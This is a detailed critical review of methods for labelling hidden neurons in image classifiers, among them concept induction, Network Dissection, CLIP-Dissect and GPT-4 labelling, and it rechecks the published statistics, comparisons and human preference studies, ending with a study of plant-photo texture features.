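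Of the 72 confirmed results, 21 run in the wrong direction. The clearest case is "cross_walk" at the 40 percent threshold, where the false alarm rate is 1.5 percent on the Google images and 9.8 percent on ADE20K. The percentages are consistent with 77 false alarms among 787 ADE20K images without a crosswalk, compared with about 12 expected from the Google error margin. ADE20K contains many ordinary street scenes, whereas many of the Google images show interiors, so this neuron has far more chances to activate by mistake on ADE20K.

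The test probably did not compare rates, since a test for lower rates should not confirm a rate that rose sixfold. Dalal's 2024 doctoral proposal, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, describes the planned test as a comparison of activation strengths. Error margins describe how often false alarms occur, but if the group applied this test to the images above each threshold, a concept could pass because its false alarms on ADE20K were weaker, even though they were more frequent.

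The Wilcoxon tests do not fix this, because they include only concepts that had already passed the first test. At the lowest threshold, all 13 of these concepts have a lower rate on ADE20K. The smallest possible one-sided p-value for 13 pairs is 1/2¹³, or 0.000122, which is the published figure. At the highest threshold, the p-value is 0.058, above the group's cut-off of 0.05. The main table of the 2024 paper gives it as below 0.05, but the appendix has the correct value. The 2026 article prints 0.058 in its table, but the text still describes the results at all four thresholds as significant.

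The validation supports the more modest conclusion that most labels cause fewer false alarms on ADE20K than on the web images if any activation counts as a detection, and that the margins at higher thresholds are unreliable as upper limits. Those margins depend on which pictures without the concept are used to test the neuron.

### From a false-alarm rate to the chance of being wrong

At the 20 percent threshold, neuron 62 has a margin of 12.4 percent for "buffet", which is the chance that the neuron activates above that level when there is no buffet. Dalal and colleagues interpret this to mean that, if the margin holds, treating such an activation as a sign of a buffet is "wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases". That does not follow, because the chance that there is no buffet when the neuron activates also depends on how common buffets are.

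Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a buffet. At most 83.6 percent of those, or about 84, will activate the neuron above the 20 percent threshold, because 83.6 percent is the target rate for all activations above zero. Of the 9,900 photographs without a buffet, 12.4 percent, or about 1,225, will activate it. At most 84 of the roughly 1,309 detections are therefore right, and at least about 94 percent are wrong.

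In general, by Bayes' rule,

share of detections that are right = t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

where t is the target rate, f is the non-target rate and b is the base rate, the share of all images that show the concept. The table applies the formula to several labels at three base rates. All rows use activations above zero except "buffet", which uses the 20 percent threshold.

| Label and neurons | t | f | b = 1% | b = 10% | b = 50% |
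|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| central_reservation, 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 1% | 11% | 53% |
| skyscraper, 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| cross_walk, 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% | 3% | 26% | 76% |
| skyscraper, 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 6% | 41% | 86% |
| buffet, 62 (above 20%) | at most 83.6% | 12.4% | at most 6% | at most 43% | at most 87% |

An activation of neuron 43 makes it only slightly more likely that an image shows a central reservation. If 10 percent of all images show one, 11 percent of the images that activate the neuron do. The group of four skyscraper neurons is much more useful, but most of its detections are still wrong when skyscrapers are rare. For the claim about buffets to be true, more than 51 percent of all images would have to show a buffet.

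The claim also fails on the group's own validation images. The ADE20K percentages for "buffet" are consistent with 887 images without a buffet, of which 229 (25.8 percent) activated neuron 62 above the 20 percent threshold. At most 163 of the 1,050 images therefore contained a buffet. Even if all of them had activated the neuron, 229 of 392 detections (58 percent) would have been wrong.

The non-target rate is still useful, because dividing the target rate by it gives the factor by which an activation raises the odds that the concept is present. For "buffet" the factor is at most 6.8 on the Google images and, if the target rate is the same there, at most 3.2 on ADE20K. For "central_reservation" it is 1.1. Unlike the share of correct detections, this factor does not depend on how common the concept is, but it changes with the kind of images.

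Dalal and colleagues write in their 2026 article that their method achieves high precision and high recall, but their tables do not give the precision of any label. They had 1,050 annotated images and the activations for each, so they could have calculated it directly.

### ConceptLens

*ConceptLens* (Dalal and Hitzler, 2024) describes a web demonstration of the method that also shows these margins. Users upload a photograph or choose one from a gallery, and the tool runs it through the same ResNet50V2 network and identifies concepts from the neurons that activate. A bar chart shows the detected concepts with their error margins, where "lower percentages indicate higher confidence".

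In an example street scene, "cross_walk" and "road" have low margins, while "automobile" and "central_reservation" have higher ones, which is a sensible ranking. Users have good reason to ignore "central_reservation" when its bar is long, because the neuron activates for so many other things. The tool therefore shows weak labels more clearly than a plain list of detected concepts would.

A margin of 12 percent beside "buffet" means that about one in eight of the search images without a buffet activated the neuron at that level. The figure is easy to misread as an 88 percent chance that the photograph shows a buffet, but it describes how the neuron responded to those search images, and it would be the same for a photograph of a dining room or a motorway.

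Users have to supply the base rate themselves. Crosswalks are common in city streets, so a low margin for "cross_walk" on a street photograph makes the label believable. The same label with the same margin on a picture of a bathroom is probably a false alarm. The margin may also be too low for users' own pictures, as it was for "buffet" and "cross_walk" on ADE20K.

In the group's later tutorial, Dalal and colleagues define the error margin differently, as the difference between the target and non-target rates, so a larger margin is better. By that definition, "cross_walk" has a margin of about 61 points. In the earlier papers its margin is 28 percent, and a smaller margin is better. Anyone who applied the tutorial's definition to the ConceptLens chart would mistake larger margins for better ones.

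Dalal and Hitzler warn that results may vary for pictures outside the ten scene categories they trained the network on. A photograph of a beach or a hospital ward can still activate the network's neurons, but the tool can describe those neurons only with labels such as "road", "pillow" and "tap and crapper". The error margins are of little use for such pictures, because the group measured them on images found by searching for those same labels.

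## Comparison with other ways of labelling neurons

Several other methods label hidden neurons by running images through a network and looking for words that match the activations. They differ from concept induction mainly in the information they require about the images and where the words come from.

### Overlap with annotated regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known earlier method. The method uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked colours, textures, materials, objects, object parts and scenes pixel by pixel. It works on convolutional layers, where a neuron's grid of values shows which parts of an image the neuron responds to.

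For each neuron, Network Dissection sets a threshold that only 0.5 percent of the neuron's activations exceed across the whole dataset. It enlarges the activation grid for each image to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. It then scores the overlap between this area and the area people marked for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron's strongest responses cover 1,000 pixels, the area marked as road covers 800, and the two share 300, the score is 300/1,500, or 0.2. Scores are usually much lower than 0.2. The concept with the highest score over the whole dataset becomes the neuron's label. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which uses Network Dissection for its evaluation, counts anything that scores above 0.04 as a detector.

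IoU avoids two weaknesses of coverage. Pixels outside both areas don't count, so a label that matches nothing scores zero however many negatives there are. The score also depends on location, so if a supposed crosswalk neuron were responding to bushes beside the road, the overlap with the crosswalk would be small.

Network Dissection needs pixel-level annotation and can give each neuron only one concept, as *CoSy* (2024) points out. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a neuron will also score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. In its usual form, the method cannot label the 64 neurons that Dalal and colleagues studied, because each of those gives one number per image and no location.

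In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the single concept with a logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not". They used beam search, keeping the ten best candidates at each step and extending them with further concepts until the formulas contained ten concepts. They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, using 1,105 concepts from ADE20K. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

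Allowing longer formulas could not have lowered the best score, because the search can still return a short one. But the longer formulas also corrected some labels. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05, while the ten-part formula scored 0.17. That formula joins eight kinds of sports ground with "or" and excludes football fields and railings, so the neuron evidently detects sports grounds in general. An ontology with a class for sports grounds could shorten the formula to a word or two. Concept induction should be good at this, but the published neuron labels contain no such classes.

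Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 of them (69 percent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31 percent were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. In 28 of the 88, the concepts in the formula had little in common except their appearance. One neuron had the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape", and Mu and Andreas concluded that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotation. In the ADE20K study, two neurons have the label "fire_escape", and neither label was confirmed. If those neurons also detect rails, no label that only joins object names with "and" could describe them.

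These formulas describe only the top 0.5 percent of a neuron's values. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore clusters each neuron's activations into several ranges and searches for a formula for each range. Concept induction similarly ignores every image whose activation falls between its two cut-offs.

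Beam search can also miss the best formula. According to La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Their algorithm avoids most of these. Where a pixel has only one annotation, the algorithm calculates exactly how adding a concept changes the score. Where annotations overlap, it calculates the highest and lowest scores the new formula could reach, and it can drop any formula that cannot beat the best one so far. They used it to show that 10 to 40 percent of beam-search explanations were not the best available when concepts overlapped.

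ECII also keeps only its 50 best candidates after each round. The neuron studies do not measure how often this discards a better label, although a full search would be easy for labels of one or two tags.

### Image-text models and language models

Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) needs no annotations at all. It relies on CLIP, a neural network trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and it gives similar lists to images and texts that belong together. The method has three steps:

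1. Use CLIP to score every image against every word on a list.
2. Run the same images through the network and record the neuron's activation for each.
3. Choose the word whose scores across the images best match the neuron's activations.

Dalal and colleagues used weighted pointwise mutual information to measure how well a word's CLIP scores match a neuron's activations. This measure favours words that fit the neuron's strongest images better than they fit images in general. For example, if a neuron's activations for four images are 9, 8, 1 and 0, a word with CLIP scores of 0.30, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.12 for those images fits the pattern. The result depends on the word list and on what CLIP can recognise, but nobody has to tag the images.

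When Dalal and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of ECII, they gave it the object tags of the positive and negative images and asked for the top three "classes of objects or general scenario" that distinguish the positives. They picked one of the three answers at random as the neuron's label. GPT-4 needs the same tags as ECII but no ontology, and it does not score how well the label fits the examples.

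### Starting from the concept

Another approach starts with the ontology and looks for its concepts inside the network. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies Towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) trained small classifiers to predict from a network's internal activations whether a concept from the ontology applies. A reasoner can then use these predictions to justify the network's output.

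Leite (2022) illustrated the approach in a seminar with an ontology of toy trains. Two of its statements say, in effect:

- ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain
- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain

The symbol ⊑ means everything in the class on the left is also in the class on the right, and ≡ means the two classes are equivalent. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a type A train, and the small classifiers detect a reinforced car and a passenger car in the network's activations. The ontology then entails that the train is a war train and therefore type A, which gives a reason for the answer in terms a user can follow.

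De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's method uses more of an ontology than the neuron studies do, because its conclusions depend on definitions and relations as well as on a hierarchy. But someone has to choose the concepts and supply labelled examples of each, so the method cannot discover a concept that nobody thought to look for. It can show that the network's internal state contains information about reinforced cars, for example, but it does not label individual neurons, since a classifier may combine many activations to detect one concept.

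### The head-to-head on the same 64 neurons

Dalal and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 to their ADE20K network and tested the resulting labels on web images in the same way as ECII's labels. The averages and the count in the first four rows below come from the published rates for individual neurons.

| | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with published results | 50 | 50 | 48 |
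| Average target activation rate | 59% | 74% | 36% |
| Average non-target activation rate | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| Labels whose target rate is the higher of the two | 39 | 45 | 17 |
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 27 | 8 |
| Neurons whose label passed the statistical test | 19 | 25 | 8 |
| Distinct labels that passed, as published | 18 | 12 | 5 |

GPT-4 successfully labelled the most neurons, and its total should probably be 26. For neuron 31, the article gives a z-score of −2.4 and a p-value of 0.164, which counts as a failure. That z-score corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.0164, so the published p-value looks like a misprint and the label appears to have passed. GPT-4's other borderline p-value is also two-sided, while those for concept induction are one-sided and therefore half as large as the two-sided values would be. This difference does not change any result, because even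 "slope", the weakest of ECII's successful labels, would pass with a two-sided p-value of about 0.04.

Concept induction did best on the number of distinct labels, and Dalal and colleagues base their case for it largely on this count. But its lead over GPT-4 is smaller than published, because the results table contains 14 distinct GPT-4 labels that passed, not 12. The figure of 12 may come from subtracting "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", which each failed for one neuron but passed for others.

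It is also unclear why more distinct labels should be better. If five neurons all respond to bathrooms, they should all get the same label. ECII gave neurons 8, 29, 36, 56 and 57 five different labels, including "tap, crapper" and "flusher, soap_dish". GPT-4 called three of them "Bathroom", one "Bathroom Interior" and one "Toilet Brush". ECII's labels would be more informative if each neuron specialised in the objects named, but the test does not compare one kind of bathroom with another.

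The table below shows the labels for six neurons, with target and non-target rates in percent.

| Neuron | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross_walk (89 / 29) | Street Scene (92 / 30) | restaurants (32 / 34) |
| 16 | mountain, bushes (87 / 25) | Urban Landscape (74 / 28) | bathroom (2 / 32) |
| 20 | fire_hydrant (6 / 13) | Street Scene (69 / 14) | buildings (14 / 20) |
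| 48 | road (100 / 74) | Urban Street Scene (99 / 55) | bedroom (9 / 60) |
| 49 | footboard, chain (89 / 67) | Bedroom (96 / 36) | bedroom (96 / 56) |
| 54 | skyscraper (99 / 70) | Home Interior (26 / 63) | dining (14 / 63) |

GPT-4's advantage comes partly from its vocabulary. Most of its successful labels are scenes, and several, such as "Bedroom", "Kitchen" and "Bathroom", are categories the network learned to recognise. ECII could not propose these. As with the "snowy_mountain" neurons in the SUN2012 study, such labels are easier to confirm than one like "footboard, chain", but they add little to the names of the network's outputs. But GPT-4 saw only one negative image per scene class, and the random choice among its three answers may have discarded a better label. ECII had all the negatives and used its top-ranked answer.

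CLIP-Dissect's results are so poor that something may have gone wrong in the run. Even labels assigned at random should, on average, have target rates about as high as their non-target rates. For 31 of the 48 neurons, the target rate of CLIP-Dissect's label was lower than its non-target rate, sometimes by a wide margin. It labelled neuron 48 "bedroom", although this neuron responded to only 9 percent of bedroom images and to every image found with "road". A mix-up in the order of the images or neurons could produce results like these, so the comparison is weak evidence against CLIP-Dissect as a method.

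Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performed better than both rivals in this test. Their figures support this for CLIP-Dissect as they ran it, but they support it for GPT-4 only if the number of distinct labels matters more than the number of neurons. For 16 neurons, ECII's label and GPT-4's both passed, so the test cannot show which of two passing labels is right. Still, Barua's *Concept Induction Using LLMs*, a short doctoral paper from 2024, describes GPT-4's results on neuron activations as not promising.

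### Concept activation vectors and regions

The second comparison concerns the layer as a whole. For each label, Dalal and colleagues collected web images that show the concept and images that do not. They ran both sets through the network, recorded the layer's 64 activations for each image, and trained a classifier on these activations to tell the two sets apart. They used 80 percent of the images for training and 20 percent for testing.

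The classifier is a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. In the linear version, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₄a₆₄ + b

A positive score means that the concept is present. The list of weights, called a concept activation vector (CAV), gives the direction in which activations change when the concept appears. A concept activation region (CAR) allows a curved boundary, which helps if images of one concept form several separate clusters.

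| Method | Concepts | Mean test accuracy, linear (CAV) | Mean test accuracy, non-linear (CAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 69 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 0.876 | 0.889 |

Concept induction has 69 concepts because Dalal and colleagues split the two-part labels and included unconfirmed ones. Its accuracies do not differ significantly from CLIP-Dissect's. GPT-4 scored significantly lower than concept induction in the linear version (p = 0.031) and significantly lower than CLIP-Dissect in the non-linear one (p = 0.049), but neither p-value is below the threshold of about 0.008 that the usual correction for six comparisons would require.

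Dalal and colleagues argue that CLIP-Dissect's slight lead comes from its shorter list. To correct for this, they compare its 22 concepts with the best 22 of the 69 induced ones, which average 0.960 in the linear version. However, keeping only the best scores always raises an average, which a shorter list does not do by itself. If scores follow a bell curve, the top third averages about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. For the induced concepts, that would be a gain of about 0.05, close to the actual gain of 0.045.

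Comparing only the best third of each list removes this advantage. In the linear version, the best 22 induced concepts average 0.960, slightly above the 0.956 for the best 7 of CLIP-Dissect's 22 concepts. CLIP-Dissect is ahead in the non-linear version, with 0.970 against 0.958.

These accuracies are also weak evidence that a neuron has the right label. Neuron 60, labelled "paper_towels, jar", responded to none of the images found with its label, yet the linear classifiers for "paper towels" and "jar" scored 0.917 and 0.967. "Dallas", one of CLIP-Dissect's labels, scored 0.955. Photographs of Dallas are likely to show skylines, which are easy to separate from most other pictures, so the classifier can score well even though the network has probably learned nothing about Dallas in particular. Dalal and colleagues do not report the average accuracy for randomly chosen words, which would be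 a useful baseline.

### Which descriptions people prefer

Two studies asked people to judge the output of concept induction. The first was *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (Widmer and colleagues, 2022), and *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) reused most of its design. Both used 45 pairs of image sets from ADE20K. Each set contained eight photographs of one kind of scene, such as bakeries or apartment buildings. Participants saw a pair of sets and chose which of two lists of seven concepts better described what the first set had and the second did not.

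ECII generated its lists from the object tags, using the Wikipedia hierarchy as background knowledge. For the human lists, three people looked at the photographs without any tags. The researchers first took the concepts that all three had named, then those that two had named, and filled any remaining places with randomly selected ones.

Widmer and colleagues compared ECII's lists with human and semi-random lists. Participants found ECII's lists more meaningful than the semi-random ones, but preferred the human list to ECII's 87 percent of the time. The first result shows that people can recognise information in ECII's output, although a semi-random list is a low standard.

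Barua and colleagues replaced the semi-random lists with lists from GPT-4, which received only the object tags. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 35 who failed more than one attention check. They report that 253 people failed none and 22 failed one, which would bring the total to 310. The analysis included 265 people, so 253 is probably a misprint for 243. Each person judged 15 of the 45 pairs, which gives 3,975 choices per comparison.

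| Comparison | Choices | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Human over ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83% |
| Human over GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63% |

Barua and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each kind of list an ability score θ for each pair of sets. According to the model, the chance that people prefer list i to list j is

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

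With ECII's score fixed at 0, GPT-4 averaged 0.72 and the human lists averaged 1.77, and all three differed significantly from each other.

Preferences varied widely between pairs of scenes. Participants preferred GPT-4 to ECII for 31 of the 45 pairs and ECII to GPT-4 for 12, with two ties. They preferred GPT-4 to the human list for eight pairs, including supermarkets against restaurants. ECII's clearest win over GPT-4 was for hotel rooms against cockpits, by 79 votes to 11. For beauty salons, GPT-4 proposed "Public Transport", which Barua and colleagues trace to tags such as "streetcar", "tram" and "trolley car". The tagged object was probably a salon trolley that ADE20K lists under the wrong synonyms, in which case GPT-4 drew a reasonable conclusion from incorrect tags.

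The studies involved no hidden neurons and used photographs grouped by scene category. The most natural description was therefore often the name of the scene, whereas ECII tends to name objects. A neuron's positive images may have something less obvious in common, such as a texture, and people could then prefer a description unrelated to what the neuron detects. Barua recognises this possible trade-off between concepts that people prefer and concepts that describe what a neuron responds to.

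A stricter test would measure whether an explanation helps someone predict what the network will do. *ConSim* (2025) runs this kind of test with language models instead of human participants, so that researchers can test many more explanations. It treats the language models' predictions as an approximation of people's, which can show where a study with people would be worthwhile.

### Whether transparency is worth the cost

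If GPT-4 labels more neurons successfully and people prefer its descriptions, the main remaining argument for ECII is that its method can be inspected. Dalal and colleagues object that using a large neural network to explain another one introduces "yet another black box". They want a method that is itself explainable, does not depend on hand-picked concepts, makes sense to people without training in deep learning, and uses meaningful relations between concepts. They accept the work of annotation and recommend concept induction as a complement to other methods, especially where users need provable correctness.

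Transparency lets anyone with the tags find the photographs that a label fails to match, check whether an annotator overlooked something, correct the tags and run the search again. The tags and scores also remain usable after a company withdraws or changes its model, which matters for audits.

But a transparent search can still produce a false label. Anyone can verify that "fire_hydrant" fits the example images for neuron 20 almost perfectly, yet GPT-4's "Street Scene" did far better on new images. Logic can prove only how well a label fits the tags. Testing whether the label describes the neuron requires experiments on the network's behaviour, and the same experiments are needed whether the label came from a reasoner, a language model or a guess.

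*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues, against Network Dissection, that a match between a unit and a concept does not show that the network uses the unit to represent that concept. The same objection applies to concept induction, and explaining how a label was found does not answer it.

The argument for transparency is strongest when people have to check and correct the labelling process itself, as in a medical setting with specialist annotations and a well-maintained ontology. For ordinary photographs, an opaque method that suggests labels and a strict test that rejects the bad ones would serve most purposes with less work. The two approaches can also be combined. For example, a language model could propose a broad label such as "bathroom fixture", and a simple count over the tags could show how well it fits.

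The features Dalal and colleagues list in concept induction's favour also need qualification. In their overview table, they credit only concept induction with "Precision and Recall", although they report target and non-target rates for all three methods in the same article. The published labels make little visible use of relations between concepts, which the group had set as a requirement.

### Methods since GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect

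The comparison dates from 2024, and the 2026 article repeats it without testing newer models. GPT-4 was given tags instead of photographs, and its prompt covered few of the negative images. Current models accept photographs and much longer prompts, so a new run could include all the examples and would not need ADE20K's annotations. It might also avoid mistakes such as the one with the salon trolley.

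Methods based on image regions also need less manual annotation than they once did. La Rosa and Gilpin note that a separate model can now mark the concepts in a dataset automatically, so compositional explanations no longer require people to outline every object. The same kind of model could supply the pseudo-labels that Dalal and colleagues suggest for concept induction. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm also finds the best formula in about the time earlier methods took to find an approximate one, although so far only for convolutional networks.

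Some newer methods make a larger change and no longer start from single neurons. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* learns directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons similar to concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector requires someone to choose the concept first, but this method learns the directions and then labels them with Network Dissection. Of the 512 directions in a ResNet18 network, 407 qualified as detectors, covering 269 different concepts, including 165 scenes, 66 objects and 22 textures.

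Some neurons, such as neuron 43, respond to many unrelated things. A direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, may isolate a concept that no single neuron does. Like a neuron, a direction gives one number per image, so concept induction could label it without changing the search.

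## Describing earlier layers by texture and edges

Object tags are of little use for labelling earlier layers, which respond mostly to lines, textures and colours. In their November 2026 study of plant photographs, Dalal and colleagues replaced the tags with measurements that a program takes from the image. They also studied convolutional layers at three depths instead of a single dense layer near the output.

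### Guessing the class from a patch of background

Image classifiers can often classify a photograph from its background alone. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, examined about 54,000 photographs of single leaves against a grey or black background. A model trained on only eight background pixels per photograph was right 49 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent for random guessing.

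In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in eight collections of plant photographs. They trained four convolutional networks (ResNet50V2, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16) on whole photographs. They then cut five 20-by-20-pixel patches from each test photograph, one from each corner and one from the centre, enlarged them to the network's input size of 224 or 299 pixels, and ran them through the network. Corner patches mostly show soil, sky or other vegetation, while a centre patch may include part of the plant.

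For six of the eight collections, the networks named the right class more often than uniform guessing would. On WeedCrop, which has two classes, they were right for 91.1 percent of the patches and 92.2 percent of the whole photographs. These scores do not show which properties of a patch the neurons respond to. The November study examined this for five of the collections, using the same four networks.

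### Measurements in place of tags

Dalal and colleagues measured each patch with UDAT, an image analysis program. Shamir, Orlov and colleagues (2008), in *Wndchrm*, describe an earlier version of most of its measurements, which they used on microscope images of cells and tissues. UDAT produces 4,041 numbers per patch, but most of them describe a mathematically transformed version of the image. Dalal and colleagues kept the 338 that describe the image directly. These fall into 13 families, including:

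- edge statistics (28 numbers), which describe how sharply brightness changes across the patch and in which directions
- Gabor filters (7), which measure how strongly the patch contains ripple-like patterns at seven frequencies
- Tamura texture (6), which covers coarseness, contrast and directionality as people perceive them
- Zernike moments (72), which describe how brightness is distributed over the patch

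Concept induction needs classes, so Dalal and colleagues cut the range of each measurement into intervals. In their example, one Gabor measurement of a patch is 0.1225. This falls between 0.105 and 0.150, one of five intervals of equal width. The ontology records it in three statements:

- The patch is linked to a value, v, by the relation hasGaborFilters_Bin2.
- v belongs to the class [0.105, 0.150].
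- [0.105, 0.150] is a subclass of GaborFilters_Bin2.

"Bin2" is the name of the measurement, one of seven from Bin0 to Bin6, and not the number of the interval. A neuron that responds to patches like this one could get the label

Image ⊓ ∃hasGaborFilters_Bin2.[0.105, 0.150]

which means an image whose value for this Gabor measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150.

The class hierarchy contributes almost nothing here. Every patch has a value for every measurement, so the broader class GaborFilters_Bin2 includes all patches and cannot distinguish them. The subclass links also do not record which intervals are adjacent, so the learner has to join several intervals with "or" to express "above 0.105".

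Unlike object tags, the data are complete, because UDAT returns every measurement for every patch. If a value is not recorded as being in an interval, it is outside that interval, so closed-world reasoning is safe and a label can use "not".

The intervals depend on the smallest and largest values in the set, so one unusual image can change all of them. Suppose the interval in the example is the third of the five, so the five run from 0.015 to 0.240. A single patch with a value of 0.600 would widen each interval to 0.117, and all the other patches would fall in the lowest two. Dalal and colleagues set the boundaries separately for each collection and patch position, and they included the held-out images they later used for testing. This breaks the separation between finding a label and testing it, but the effect on the test is probably small because the boundaries contain no information about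 activations and so cannot create a link between a measurement and a neuron.

### From 105,000 runs to 13,164 validated labels

The selected layers have between 256 and 2,048 neurons. Dalal and colleagues chose 50 per layer, using 70 percent of the patches. They discarded the quarter of neurons whose activations varied least, then kept the 100 whose activations correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with the network's confidence in its answer. They then took the 50 of these that varied most. The results may therefore not hold for a typical neuron in the layer.

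They sorted the patches by the usual 80 and 20 percent cut-offs, but left out patches with an activation of exactly zero. CELOE, DL-Learner's step-by-step search, then looked for the best expression for up to 60 seconds. Each run used one family of measurements, so a label can't combine edges with coarseness, for example, but a neuron can have several labels from different families. There were 105,000 runs in total, from five collections, five patch positions, 84 combinations of layer and family, and 50 neurons each.

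The table follows these runs to the end. The third and fifth rows add up the published counts for the individual collections and positions.

| Stage | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron and family selected | 105,000 | 100% |
| CELOE returned an expression | 77,027 | 73.4% |
| The expression could be read as a set of intervals | 60,941 | 58.0% |
| Enough held-out patches for a test | 48,013 | 45.7% |
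| Significant difference in activation | 22,332 | 21.3% |
| Difference also large enough (validated) | 13,164 | 12.5% |

Dalal and colleagues report that they validated 27.4 percent of the labels they tested, or 12.5 percent of all the neurons and families they tried.

Zernike moments, the largest family, produced no usable label. All 7,759 runs that returned an answer gave "Thing", the class that contains everything. DL-Learner had given an equally uninformative answer on the largest ADE20K problems when it hit its time limit, and the 60-second limit here may have been too short for 72 measurements.

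### Cliff's delta

To test a label, Dalal and colleagues split the remaining 30 percent of the patches into those that match it and those that do not. Each group needed at least three patches. They then used the Mann-Whitney U test to check whether the matching patches had higher activations.

With enough images, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, gives an example in which the same difference in blood sugar has a p-value of 0.278 with 10 people per group and 0.014 with 50. Dalal and colleagues therefore also required a minimum effect size, measured by Cliff's delta:

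δ = (pairs won − pairs lost) / all pairs

Delta (δ) uses the same pairs as the Mann-Whitney test and counts a pair as won if the matching patch has the higher activation. In the earlier example, with 11 pairs won and one lost, δ is (11 − 1)/12, or 0.83. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that every matching patch has a higher activation than every non-matching patch.

The study required a delta of at least 0.33, which corresponds to winning about 66.5 percent of pairs if ties count as half. This is stricter than the second stage of the ADE20K test, which "slope" passed by winning about 60 percent of its pairs, a delta of 0.2. The 0.33 cut-off is one convention for a "medium" effect, and Peres lists another that starts at 0.28.

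Delta is poor at detecting labels that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to all patches in the top two intervals of an edge measurement, but its label names only the top one. Patches in the top interval still have higher activations than most of the others, so the label passes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests inverse AUC, which differs from delta only in scale, for this weakness. After the researchers deleted half of a correct concept's labels at random, the score did not drop noticeably for about 47 percent of the units. Correlation and F1 passed the same test.

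Dalal and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests. If none of the 48,013 labels had anything to do with its neuron, about 2,400 would still be significant at the 0.05 level. The actual number was 22,332, so chance explains only a small part of the result.

Chance matters more for WeedCrop, where 1,642 of 5,652 labels were significant and chance alone could produce about 280. The effect-size rule gave little extra protection there, removing only one of the 1,642 labels, compared with 3,882 of 6,046 for Cassava, a much larger collection of cassava leaf photographs. WeedCrop's test groups were probably often so small that only a large difference could be significant.

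### Results by depth and type of measurement

The share of tested labels that passed fell steadily with depth. The table gives the pass rates for all families together, averaged over the 25 combinations of collection and patch position, and for seven individual families.

| Measurements | Middle | Middle-deep | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 40.2% | 26.9% | 12.0% |
| Edge statistics | 64.5% | no result | no result |
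| Gabor filters | 60.9% | no result | no result |
| Tamura texture | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier (spatial frequencies) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| Fractal features (roughness) | 41.5% | 31.7% | no result |
| First four moments (brightness statistics) | 17.5% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Object statistics (shapes in the patch) | no result | no result | 8.5% |

Edge statistics and Gabor filters have the highest rates, but Dalal and colleagues tested them only in the middle layers, where most families do best. Tamura texture has a rate of 48.5 percent over all depths, 16 points behind edge statistics, but the gap shrinks to nine points when comparing the middle layers alone.

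The mix of families also exaggerates the effect of depth. The overall rate falls by 70 percent from the middle to the deep layers, while the rate for Tamura texture falls by 39 percent. But the decline is real, since it also appears within Tamura, Chebyshev–Fourier and the moments, which each have results at all three depths.

Coverage was uneven because Dalal and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to mark each combination of layer and family as "test", "optional" or "skip", and ran only those marked "test". According to the main text, the model received the layers' sizes and descriptions of the families, but the prompt in the appendix contains only names. Claude based its choices on what is generally known about convolutional networks, so the study looked for edge detectors where researchers already expected them and could not have found them in deeper layers.

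Claude also reserved colour histograms and overall intensity statistics for early layers. The study did not include those layers, so no neuron could get a label from the colour family. This is a serious gap in a study of backgrounds, because soil, sky and leaves differ in colour. The eight background pixels in Noyan's experiment can have contained little besides colour and brightness.

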